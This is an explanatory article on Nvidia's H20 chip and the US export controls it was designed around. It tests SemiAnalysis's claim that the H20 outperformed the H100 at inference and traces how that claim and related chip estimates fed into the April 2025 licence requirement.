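# SemiAnalysis's argument that Nvidia's H20 mattered for Chinese AI inference

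## The H20 chip and the export rules it was built to satisfy

The H20 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. It can do about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which those rules keep out of China, so it is poorly suited to building AI models. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the H20 ran finished models faster than the H100, and much of the later argument over selling the H20 to China concerns that claim.

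### Training, inference and the two speeds of a chip

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, and software that uses them to predict how a text continues. In *training*, a program sets the parameters by repeatedly running huge amounts of text through the model, measuring how far off the predictions are, and adjusting the parameters. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce output. In both, the model handles text as *tokens*, fragments that are often a short word or part of a longer one.

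A chip's usefulness for either job depends mainly on two speeds. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do in a second, measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) or, for current chips, trillions of FLOPS (TFLOPS). *Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory in a second, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). The parameters are stored in memory, so even a fast processor has to wait for them to arrive before it can do the arithmetic. Makers of AI chips therefore mount stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) beside the processor. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND named SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as manufacturers of HBM.

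Inference has two stages. During *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory for all the prompt's tokens. During *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, it has to read the parameters again, along with the *KV cache*, a stored record of the earlier tokens that grows with the text. If the parameters take up 70 GB and the chip reads memory at 4 TB/s, one pass through them takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators can generate more tokens per pass by serving several requests together (the number of requests is the *batch size*), but each request has its own KV cache to store and read.

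Chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training, according to Somala in *Ban the H20*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that compute typically limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference. A long prompt or a large batch gives the processor much more work, so memory bandwidth is not always the limit.

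### The rule of October 2022 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, set two conditions for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters to China needed a licence only for chips that met both.

The first condition concerned compute. BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold with 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. (Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them in the same time.) The second condition concerned *interconnect* speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Its threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Interconnect matters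 because training a large model takes thousands of chips that have to keep passing results to one another.

The H100 was far over both limits. Its 989 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers come to about 15,800 on the BIS measure, more than three times the limit, and its NVLink connection (Nvidia's own link between chips) runs at 900 gigabytes per second. For the H800, Nvidia kept the same 16-bit performance but cut the NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Lenovo Press product guide. PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server, adds another 128. The total of 528 was below the second limit, so the H800 no longer met both conditions for control.

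Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in the SemiAnalysis article *Wafer Wars*, judged that chips such as the H800 and the earlier A800 kept "near identical performance in actual AI applications" despite the export limits, and put shipments of the two at hundreds of thousands of units. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen called the H800 a degraded H100 and discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek's final training run on H800s, which cost an estimated $5.576 million.

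The 2022 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. Its interconnect test covered only traffic to and from chips "other than volatile memories". HBM is volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a company could make the connection between the processor and HBM as fast as it liked.

### The rule of October 2023 and the H20

A year later BIS closed the gap that had let the H800 through. It dropped the interconnect test and, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined two quantities:

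- *Total processing performance* (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- *Performance density* = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is therefore the advertised speed times the bit length, much as before. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the computing power of a forbidden one.

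The thresholds form two tiers. The upper tier covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of lower-tier chips could avoid a licence application by notifying BIS in advance and waiting 25 days to learn whether the government objected.

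The H20 does 148 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and 296 on 8-bit numbers, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, a little over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. At that TPP, a chip escapes both tiers if its density stays under 3.2, which for the H20 means more than 740 square millimetres of logic silicon. At 2,400, the permitted density would have halved, and the chip would have needed more than 1,500 square millimetres. The rules favour a maker that starts from a big, fast design and disables part of it, because this lowers the TPP without reducing the area. IFP describes the H20 as a downgraded chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

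Neither formula has a term for memory. BIS said the new thresholds were meant to ensure control of chips "for AI training", and compute is the right measure for that purpose. But the formulas let Nvidia give a chip with little compute the best memory available. Heim said on ChinaTalk that the company "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". The H20 has six stacks of HBM, while the H100 has five. BIS restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but the restriction covered only memory sold on its own, not memory already mounted on a chip. IFP's *The H20 Problem* proposed closing this gap, for instance by making memory bandwidth a third control parameter.

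Once the interconnect test ended, Nvidia could also restore full NVLink speed, so the H20 exchanges data with other GPUs more than twice as fast as the H800 did.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute, dense (TFLOPS) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit compute, dense (TFLOPS) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
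| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

The H100 and H800 columns describe the SXM version, which is made for large servers and is faster than the plug-in card. The H100 figures come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*. The H800's compute and memory figures are inferred from the H100's, because Lenovo Press lists only two differences between the chips. These are NVLink speed and performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing uses but language models hardly need.

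Confusing "dense" and "sparse" speeds is the most common source of error in comparisons of these chips. Nvidia's processors can skip some of the zeros in a calculation if the zeros fall in a fixed pattern. This doubles the speed, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled, "sparse" figure. For example, its data sheet for the H200, which uses the same logic die as the H100 with better memory, gives 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the dense figure, 989. BIS counts only dense operations. By that measure the H100 is 6.7 times faster than the H20, which agrees with Heim's "seven times worse". A useful side-by-side list, Chiao (2023), *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, gives 148 TFLOPS for the H20 but up to 1,979, the sparse figure, for the H100, so dividing one by the other wrongly gives a gap of thirteen times.

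An official datasheet for the H20 is hard to find. When a would-be buyer, 12150073, asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the answer was to contact the sales team. The available figures come from the trade press and analysts. Somala, Chiao and TweakTown all give 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and a TPP just under 2,400 is what one would expect of a chip that Nvidia built to satisfy the export rules.

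### Licences and is-informed letters

A licence requirement obliges the exporter to apply to BIS before shipping, so it is not formally a ban. The outcome depends on the review policy. For chips over the thresholds and bound for China, that policy is a *presumption of denial*, meaning officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. The 2023 rule applied a presumption of approval to most buyers in a number of other countries, for whom the licence is closer to a formality.

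A chip below the thresholds can still need a licence, depending on how the buyer will use it. In IFP's reading, Nvidia could generally sell lesser chips such as the H20 freely to Chinese customers, but not for use in a "supercomputer". The regulations define a supercomputer by its total performance, so IFP counts a large enough cluster of H20s as one.

BIS can extend a licence requirement in two ways. It can publish a rule, which applies to every exporter. The 2023 rule appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, mostly took effect on 17 November and was open to public comment until 18 December. This was the quick procedure, in which comments come after the rule instead of before it. BIS can also send an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that certain exports now need a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. The requirement binds only that company and takes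 effect when the letter arrives, without publication or a comment period. It does not change the general thresholds. A milder "red flag" letter obliges the company to investigate a suspicious order but does not itself stop the shipment. The government chose an is-informed letter for the H20 in April 2025.

### SemiAnalysis

Dylan Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, which says it began as a solo venture in 2020 and has since become a team. It publishes long technical articles on chips, data centres and the companies that build them, often with production estimates and financial forecasts. Its income comes from subscriptions and sales of its supply-chain data. Many articles have a free opening followed by a paywall, including its two pieces on the export rules from autumn 2023. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which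 deals with H20 shipments, is also labelled "Paid".

Those two pieces from 2023 suggest that the firm was well informed about the chips Nvidia had made but less reliable in predicting what the company would or could do next. On 24 October, Patel and colleagues argued that Nvidia could not design another chip for China under the new rules, because the density limit would force it back to the level of the V100, a chip from 2017. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had done so with the H20 and two smaller chips, and admitted their surprise. They had the news while the chips were still samples, but they expected mass production within a month, whereas TweakTown later reported a start in the second quarter of 2024.

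The claim that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference also comes from the November article. It is in the free opening, but the fuller discussion of performance was for subscribers.

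## SemiAnalysis's case that the H20 was strong at inference

SemiAnalysis first made its claim about the H20's speed in November 2023, before any company had released a *reasoning model*, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. In 2025, the firm argued first that the H20 suited such models and then that it helped companies train them. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the model, batch size or software for the speed comparison in the free openings of its articles, so readers without a subscription can check whether the figure is plausible but cannot repeat any test behind it.

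### From a speed claim to an argument about reasoning

On 9 November 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that one of the new China chips was over 20% faster than the H100. They didn't specify which chip in the article's opening, but they named the H20 in the headline. Patel told Fierce Electronics that he got his information about the chips from a "Taiwan source".

The next piece, *DeepSeek Debates*, appeared on 31 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had drawn worldwide attention. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that DeepSeek ran inference more efficiently on the H20 because of its larger and faster memory. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That leaves some 30,000 H20s, although the article gives no number for them and refers partly to orders. They also estimated that Nvidia had made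 over 1 million H20s in nine months. All these figures are SemiAnalysis's own estimates, from a model it sells.

Patel gives his fullest open explanation in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, an early 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that "the H20 is actually better for certain tasks" and named reasoning as the task. His argument concerns the KV cache, which grows during decode and has to stay in memory until the answer is finished. A chat answer is short, but a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens. Its cache leaves less room for other users, so the batch shrinks and the operator pays for a server that serves fewer people. Larger and faster memory eases both problems.

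Patel said in the interview that the H20 had a third of the H100's compute on paper and perhaps half or 60% in practice, but its specified compute is 15% of the H100's. He and the other guest, Nathan Lambert, also said that memory use grows with the square of the text's length, but the cache grows in proportion to the length. The total data read over a whole answer does include a part that grows with the square, because the chip rereads the growing cache for every token.

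Finally, SemiAnalysis argued that the H20 helped companies improve their models as well as run them, because *reinforcement learning* (RL) relies on inference. In RL, a model uses inference to produce many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters in favour of the better ones. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that RL therefore made inference chips part of the training process, and repeated that the H20 beat the H100 at inference. On 8 September Patel and colleagues wrote that most RL compute is inference, and that the H20 is good at inference, especially the H20E, a variant with more memory. They imagined Chinese models "pre-trained via H800s, post-trained on H20s" and then served on H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips.

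### A worked example

The speed claim is easy to test on an idealised model. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, uses all of them for every token, and has a KV cache small enough to ignore. Each pass through the model then involves two jobs, which the chip can do at the same time:

- *Reading:* 70 GB ÷ memory bandwidth
- *Arithmetic:* batch size × 140 billion operations ÷ compute

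The 140 billion operations are one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Generation speed depends on whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or reading from memory. For a single request, the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, while reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, as calculated earlier, and 20.9 on the H100, at 3.35 TB/s. Memory reads therefore take up nearly all the time on both chips, and the H20 generates about 19% more tokens per second.

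That is close enough to SemiAnalysis's "over 20%" to suggest that the firm compared the chips under conditions where only memory mattered. The H20's extra capacity could explain the small difference, since a single H20 has 26 GB left for caches once the parameters are loaded, compared with 10 GB on an H100.

Larger batches change the result. All requests share one reading of the parameters, but each adds its own arithmetic:

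| Batch size | H20, ms per pass | H100, ms per pass | H20, tokens/s | H100, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 1,829 | 1,531 |
| 44 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 2,114 | 2,106 |
| 64 | 30.3 | 20.9 | 2,114 | 3,063 |
| 128 | 60.5 | 20.9 | 2,114 | 6,126 |
| 256 | 121.1 | 20.9 | 2,114 | 12,251 |

The H20 reaches its peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second at a batch size of about 37 requests. Beyond that, adding requests makes each one take longer without increasing total throughput. The H20 loses its lead over the H100 at a batch size of about 44. The H100, which peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second, keeps gaining throughput until the batch size reaches nearly 300.

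Prefill processes a prompt's tokens together, like a very large batch. A 4,000-token prompt takes at least 1.9 seconds on the H20 and 0.28 on the H100. With one user at a time, the H20 makes up the lost time after generating about 470 tokens, but many chat answers are shorter. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would finish after about 177 seconds on the H20 and 209 on the H100, so the new models did strengthen SemiAnalysis's original claim, provided the batch stays small.

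Real chips fall well short of these speeds. SemiAnalysis calculated in August 2026, in its benchmark series *InferenceX Articles*, that the bandwidth of a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would allow one user 3,047 tokens a second on the model GLM-5, but the best result it had measured with conventional software was 256. The firm blames the time spent starting and synchronising many small programs, which faster memory does not reduce. If this added 10 milliseconds to each pass on both chips in the example, the H20's lead would fall from 19% to 12%.

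### Long contexts and DeepSeek's compressed cache

Each request has its own KV cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read, which helps the H20. If each request in the example had a 1 GB cache, the H20 would keep its lead up to a batch of about 120. With caches above 1.6 GB, the H100 would never overtake it. These figures leave out the arithmetic of attention, the step in which the model compares a new token with the earlier ones. In conventional models, a request's cache can reach tens of gigabytes, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University.

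Memory capacity can matter more than speed. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each. The model fits on a server with eight H20s, which has 768 GB of memory, but not on one with eight H100s, which has 640 GB.

The argument about long contexts is weaker for DeepSeek's models, which use *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) to compress the cache. Patel and colleagues put the saving at about 93% compared with standard attention. A 1 GB cache would shrink to 67 MB, and the batch size at which the H20 loses its lead would drop from 120 back to 46.

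MLA also requires more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, because all the model's attention heads (units that make separate comparisons with the earlier tokens) use the same compressed record. Each head does roughly two operations per byte. The H20 can do 37 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 can do 295. If an operator splits DeepSeek's 128 heads over eight chips, each chip does about 32 operations per byte, just under the H20's limit. If each chip handles all 128 heads for its own share of the users, it does about 256, which is within the H100's limit but well above the H20's.

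Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *FlashMLA-ETAP*, measured the first arrangement, with 16 heads on an H20. With a context of 64,000 tokens and a batch of 16, DeepSeek's own attention program, FlashMLA, reached only 32 of the chip's 148 TFLOPS. Hopper chips multiply in blocks of at least 64 rows, so with 16 heads three quarters of each block was padding. The researchers rearranged the calculation so that the long context filled the rows instead, and reached 89 TFLOPS. Doubling the batch brought no more gain. They think the chip had run out of compute, although 89 TFLOPS is only 60% of its peak. Chinese engineers had to rewrite software designed for the H100 before they could get the most out of the H20.

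DeepSeek's service also ran under conditions that suit the H100. SemiAnalysis itself reported that the company served users slowly, at about 20 tokens a second, to batch as many requests as possible. In a description of its system reproduced by the cloud company Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek says that all inference for R1 and its sister model V3 ran on H800s. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, four weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, the service used an average of 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 chips. DeepSeek may have used H20s for other work or still been waiting for deliveries, but its description contradicts the idea that H20s ran its cheap public service.

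### Splitting prefill and decode

The comparison so far assumes that one chip does both stages of inference. Large operators now usually run prefill on one group of servers and decode on another, and send the KV cache across the network. This helps even if all the chips are alike, because new prompts no longer interrupt answers in progress. An operator with different kinds of chips can also assign each kind to the stage it suits better.

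Prefill and decode differ enough to make this worthwhile. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) estimates that prefill on an H100 is limited by compute once the prompt exceeds about 256 tokens, while conventional attention (not MLA) during decode needs about one operation per byte and leaves over 99% of the chip's compute idle. *SPAD* (2025) likewise found in simulations that extra bandwidth did little for prefill and that extra processor cores sped up decode less than proportionally.

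An H20 that only decodes avoids the 1.9 seconds of prompt processing, its worst weakness in the comparison. Its batch size is still limited, which *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) partly addresses by splitting the work more finely between chips. Many large models, including DeepSeek's, are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters. The MegaScale-Infer system ran attention on H20s and the expert blocks, which need more arithmetic, on L40S chips, which offer a lot of compute for their price.

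Mixing chips has drawbacks. In Moonshot AI's *Prefill-as-a-Service* test, a system with a separate cluster of faster chips for long prompts served 54% more requests than a uniform system, but about 15% more at equal cost. The network can also become the bottleneck. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, one server running the model MiniMax-M2.5 produced cache data at about 60 gigabits per second, more than an ordinary link between data centres can carry. An operator with identical machines can also move them between prefill and decode as demand shifts. For a Chinese company, the obvious pairing was H800s for prefill and H20s for decode, but this required a stock of H800s from before the 2023 rule.

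### Measured results

The most detailed H20 test comes from engineers at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, which runs very large numbers of H20s. In *Together with SGLang* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 with SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. They ran prefill and decode on separate servers and used prompts of about 4,000 tokens. A few months earlier, the SGLang team had tested DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, on H100s (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs*, 2025).

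| Per server of eight chips | H20 (Zhang and colleagues) | H100 (LMSYS) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, tokens/s | 16,500 | 50,302 |
| Output, tokens/s | 5,700 | 17,373 |
| Decode batch per chip | 48 | 128 |
| Chips working together in decode | 16 | 72 |

The H100 server was about three times as fast at both stages, though the set-ups were not equal. The H100 team partly simulated multi-token prediction and accepted about 100 milliseconds between a user's tokens, while Ant promised less than 70 even in its slowest service tier. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 14,800 output tokens a second for an H800 server in normal operation, 2.6 times the H20 figure. These gaps are much smaller than the 6.7-fold difference in compute. In prefill, the H20s reached roughly half of their peak compute and the H100s about a quarter, judging by the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek's models use per token. But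 the H20 was still slower in both comparisons, not 20% faster.

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, which makes the H800 2.85 times as expensive. At those prices, the H20 and H800 servers would produce output tokens at about the same cost.

Ant's tests also show where compute becomes the limit. In multi-token prediction, the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, which takes extra arithmetic but means reading the parameters less often. Longer drafts raised the H20's output from 43 to 52 tokens a second with one request per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests, because the chip no longer had compute to spare. This happened at a somewhat smaller batch than the 37 in the worked example, though the two models are very different. Zhang and colleagues add that the H20 could not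 meet their response-time targets at batches of 64 or 128.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), published in August, reports a newer test that shows the H20 at its best. A team from Ant ran a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on eight H20s with 141 GB of memory each, and a single user got up to 271 tokens a second. The best figure reported for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7, only 1.42 times as much, although that chip has 1.67 times the bandwidth and, at the precisions used, about 46 times the compute. Much of the speed came from software. In a related set-up on two servers, drafting raised one user's speed from about 38 tokens a second to at least 148. As in the earlier tests, the H20's advantage fades as the batch grows. With 4,000-token prompts, doubling the requests per chip from 16 to 32 raised output by only 30%, from 584 to 760 tokens a second.

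### Reinforcement learning

The evidence for the RL argument is better, but it also depends on price. Yan and colleagues measured both halves of RL on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Generating attempts cost about 2.7 times less per token on H20s than on H800s, and updating the parameters cost about 3.1 times less on H800s. But an H20 rents for 2.85 times less, so it was about 5% slower than an H800 at generation. The H800 was almost nine times as fast at updates, a bigger gap than the specifications imply. The H800's rent is probably high partly because the export rules had cut off the supply.

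The researchers then compared three clusters of about equal cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster, which used H20s for generation and H800s for updates, finished 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the others. In *StreamRL* (2025), moving the generation for a 7-billion-parameter model from H800s to 32 H20s raised throughput per unit of hardware cost by 23–31%. *RollArt* (2025) describes the same division of labour as typical.

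The claim that most RL compute is inference depends on how compute is measured and which chips are used. Updating on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, but generation can still take up most of the chip time because it uses chips so inefficiently. If each token is used for one update, Yan and colleagues' figures put generation at nearly 80% of the cost per token on H800s but about 30% on H20s, so a company that had only H20s would spend most of its RL budget on the updates.

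## What led to the licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. SemiAnalysis had argued that the H20 was useful for inference because of its memory bandwidth, which BIS had not previously used to decide which AI chips need a licence. But the government told Nvidia that it was imposing the requirement because buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

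### The notice and its cost

NVIDIA (2025) described the notice in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement applies to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the export rules). It also applies to exports to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these countries, such as foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

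On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this the next day. That evening the Commerce Department confirmed that it was imposing licence requirements on the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. A spokesperson said only that the department was acting on the president's directive to protect national and economic security.

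Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves, and booked $4.5 billion in its results of 28 May (NVIDIA, 2025). It also lost sales. The H20 had brought in $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's revenue that quarter, when the notice arrived with 18 days of the quarter left. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s before the quarter ended, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

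### The bandwidth limits

Nvidia described the scope of the requirement by comparison with the H20, without giving figures. In the same week Intel, which makes the competing Gaudi series of AI chips, told Chinese clients that a chip would need a licence if it reached any one of three numerical limits, according to The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report.

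| | Licence needed from (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 | about 1,030 |
| Sum of the two | 1,700 | about 5,030 |

The H20's input-output bandwidth is the sum of 900 GB/s for NVLink and 128 GB/s for PCIe, assuming it has the same PCIe connection as the H800. The Financial Times reported that the H20 far exceeds the limits. Its memory bandwidth does, as does the total of its memory and input-output bandwidth. Its input-output bandwidth alone seems to be slightly below the limit, so the chip needs a licence because of its memory bandwidth.

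Nvidia would have had to cut the H20's memory speed to less than about 670 GB/s, a sixth of its actual speed, to keep the sum of memory and connection speeds under 1,700 GB/s without slowing the connections.

BIS does not have to publish an is-informed letter, so the only source for these figures was at first one newspaper's account of Intel's message. Six months later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, put the same three limits into the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. He did not explain in the bill where the limits came from, but the match suggests that Intel's figures were right and applied to other companies too. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* lists the H20 among the chips the bill would cover.

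In January 2026, BIS published a rule that made chips eligible for a more lenient licence review if their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s and their total processing performance was below 21,000, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026).

### The supercomputer rule

The H20 was below the general thresholds, so BIS needed a forbidden use to justify its letter, and it relied on the supercomputer rule. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

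The Institute for Progress calculated that 2,703 H20s would be enough and would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. It counted 74 TFLOPS per chip, the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format. In a July 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar put the number at roughly 4,550, which corresponds to the 44 TFLOPS that the H20 reaches on full 32-bit numbers. Both figures are small for companies that buy hundreds of thousands of such chips.

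The institute also argued that the Chinese company Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, and the institute estimated that training the model on fewer than 2,703 of them would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in less than two months. The institute also cited an independent analysis in support, but acknowledged that Tencent's instructions cover only *fine-tuning*, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The code alone therefore does not show that Tencent did the main training on H20s.

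The legal definition of a supercomputer depends on arithmetic speed and volume, so it does not explain why the government chose bandwidth limits. Nellis and Freifeld suggest that the H20's fast connections to memory and to other chips could make it useful in a supercomputer despite its low compute. Officials worried about inference would also have limited memory bandwidth, but they could not have cited inference in an is-informed letter because no rule prohibited exporting a chip just because it ran models well. Whatever their motive, the supercomputer rule was the quickest legal route. Heim, speaking on ChinaTalk in August 2025, summarized the administration's position as saying that the chip was simply too good.

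### How the case against the H20 reached Washington

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the export control system. Nine days later, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They asked him to consider controls on the H20 and similar chips as part of the review, and to crack down on chips designed for inference. They wrote that DeepSeek had used H20s extensively, and cited a 25 January blog post by Heim. They did not cite SemiAnalysis, which published *DeepSeek Debates* two days after their letter.

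In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, a version of that post for ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. In February, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from Heim's organisation, called it vital to restrict chips optimised for running models, such as the H20. Heim and SemiAnalysis were not entirely independent sources, since Patel and colleagues credited a figure in *DeepSeek Debates* to both him and their own firm.

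Somala, who had worked for the select committee, published *Ban the H20* on 7 March. He wrote that the H20 had 20% higher peak output than the H100 and, at low batch sizes, took 25% less time between tokens. (The difference in memory bandwidth alone would cut that time by about 16%.) He acknowledged that DeepSeek's compressed cache weakened the H20's advantage for short and medium contexts.

He argued for acting quickly because a chip too old to train a leading model can still run one for years. Every delay therefore adds to a Chinese stock of inference chips that later controls cannot remove. A comment printed after the article presents an argument for letting the sales continue, which is that if Nvidia withdrew, Chinese chipmakers would earn the money and could spend it on developing training chips. The commenter thought this reasoning failed once reinforcement learning made inference chips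 useful for building models as well.

Ten days later, the Institute for Progress proposed a memory bandwidth limit in its response to the White House science office, which was collecting advice for an AI action plan. It argued for the limit at length in *The H20 Problem* on 15 April. The Information had reported on 2 April that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 each, the institute calculated, that came to 1.33 million chips, which the buyers would have to divide among 494 clusters to stay below its supercomputer threshold.

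The institute called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI. It noted that Colossus used H100s but didn't say how much this changes the comparison. 1.33 million H20s have almost exactly the same 16-bit compute as 200,000 H100s, but about eight times the memory bandwidth. The order was therefore much more alarming to people who, like the institute, thought inference mattered. The institute wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, without limiting the claim to particular batch sizes. It added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so halting H20 production would free factory capacity for American buyers.

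*The H20 Problem* recommended that BIS send Nvidia an is-informed letter under the supercomputer rule and then write a new rule for inference chips. The government had notified Nvidia of the licence requirement six days earlier, but the public did not know. On the day of the notice, NPR had reported that the administration was backing off its plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence. When Nvidia disclosed the requirement, the institute added a note that its first recommendation was no longer necessary.

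The House Select Committee on China released its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April, a day after the disclosure. The report recommended controls on more chips that "perform well in inference or training", with the H20 as its example, but gave no source for the chip's performance. For DeepSeek's stock of chips, it relied on SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 Hopper chips and added 10,000 older A100s. It listed 30,000 of the Hopper chips as H20s. Claims Journal (2025) attributed the total of 60,000 to SemiAnalysis.

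The estimate gained authority as politicians repeated it. In July, Moolenaar cited the figure of 30,000 H20s as a finding of his committee's report, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He also wrote to the commerce secretary that H20s had "directly enabled" DeepSeek's R1, citing the report. The report counts H20s among DeepSeek's chips but contains no evidence about which chips the company used to develop R1.

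### SemiAnalysis's part in the decision

The advocates used SemiAnalysis's work mainly for numbers of chips. Only the Institute for Progress cited it for the speed comparison:

| 2025 | Document | Figures credited to SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Letter to Waltz | None |
| 7 March | *Ban the H20* | Over 1 million H20s produced |
| 9 April | Notice to Nvidia | |
| 15 April | *The H20 Problem* | 20% speed advantage, DeepSeek's chips, H20 production |
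| 16 April | *DeepSeek Unmasked* | DeepSeek's 60,000 chips, production for China |
| 18 July | Letter to the commerce secretary | None |

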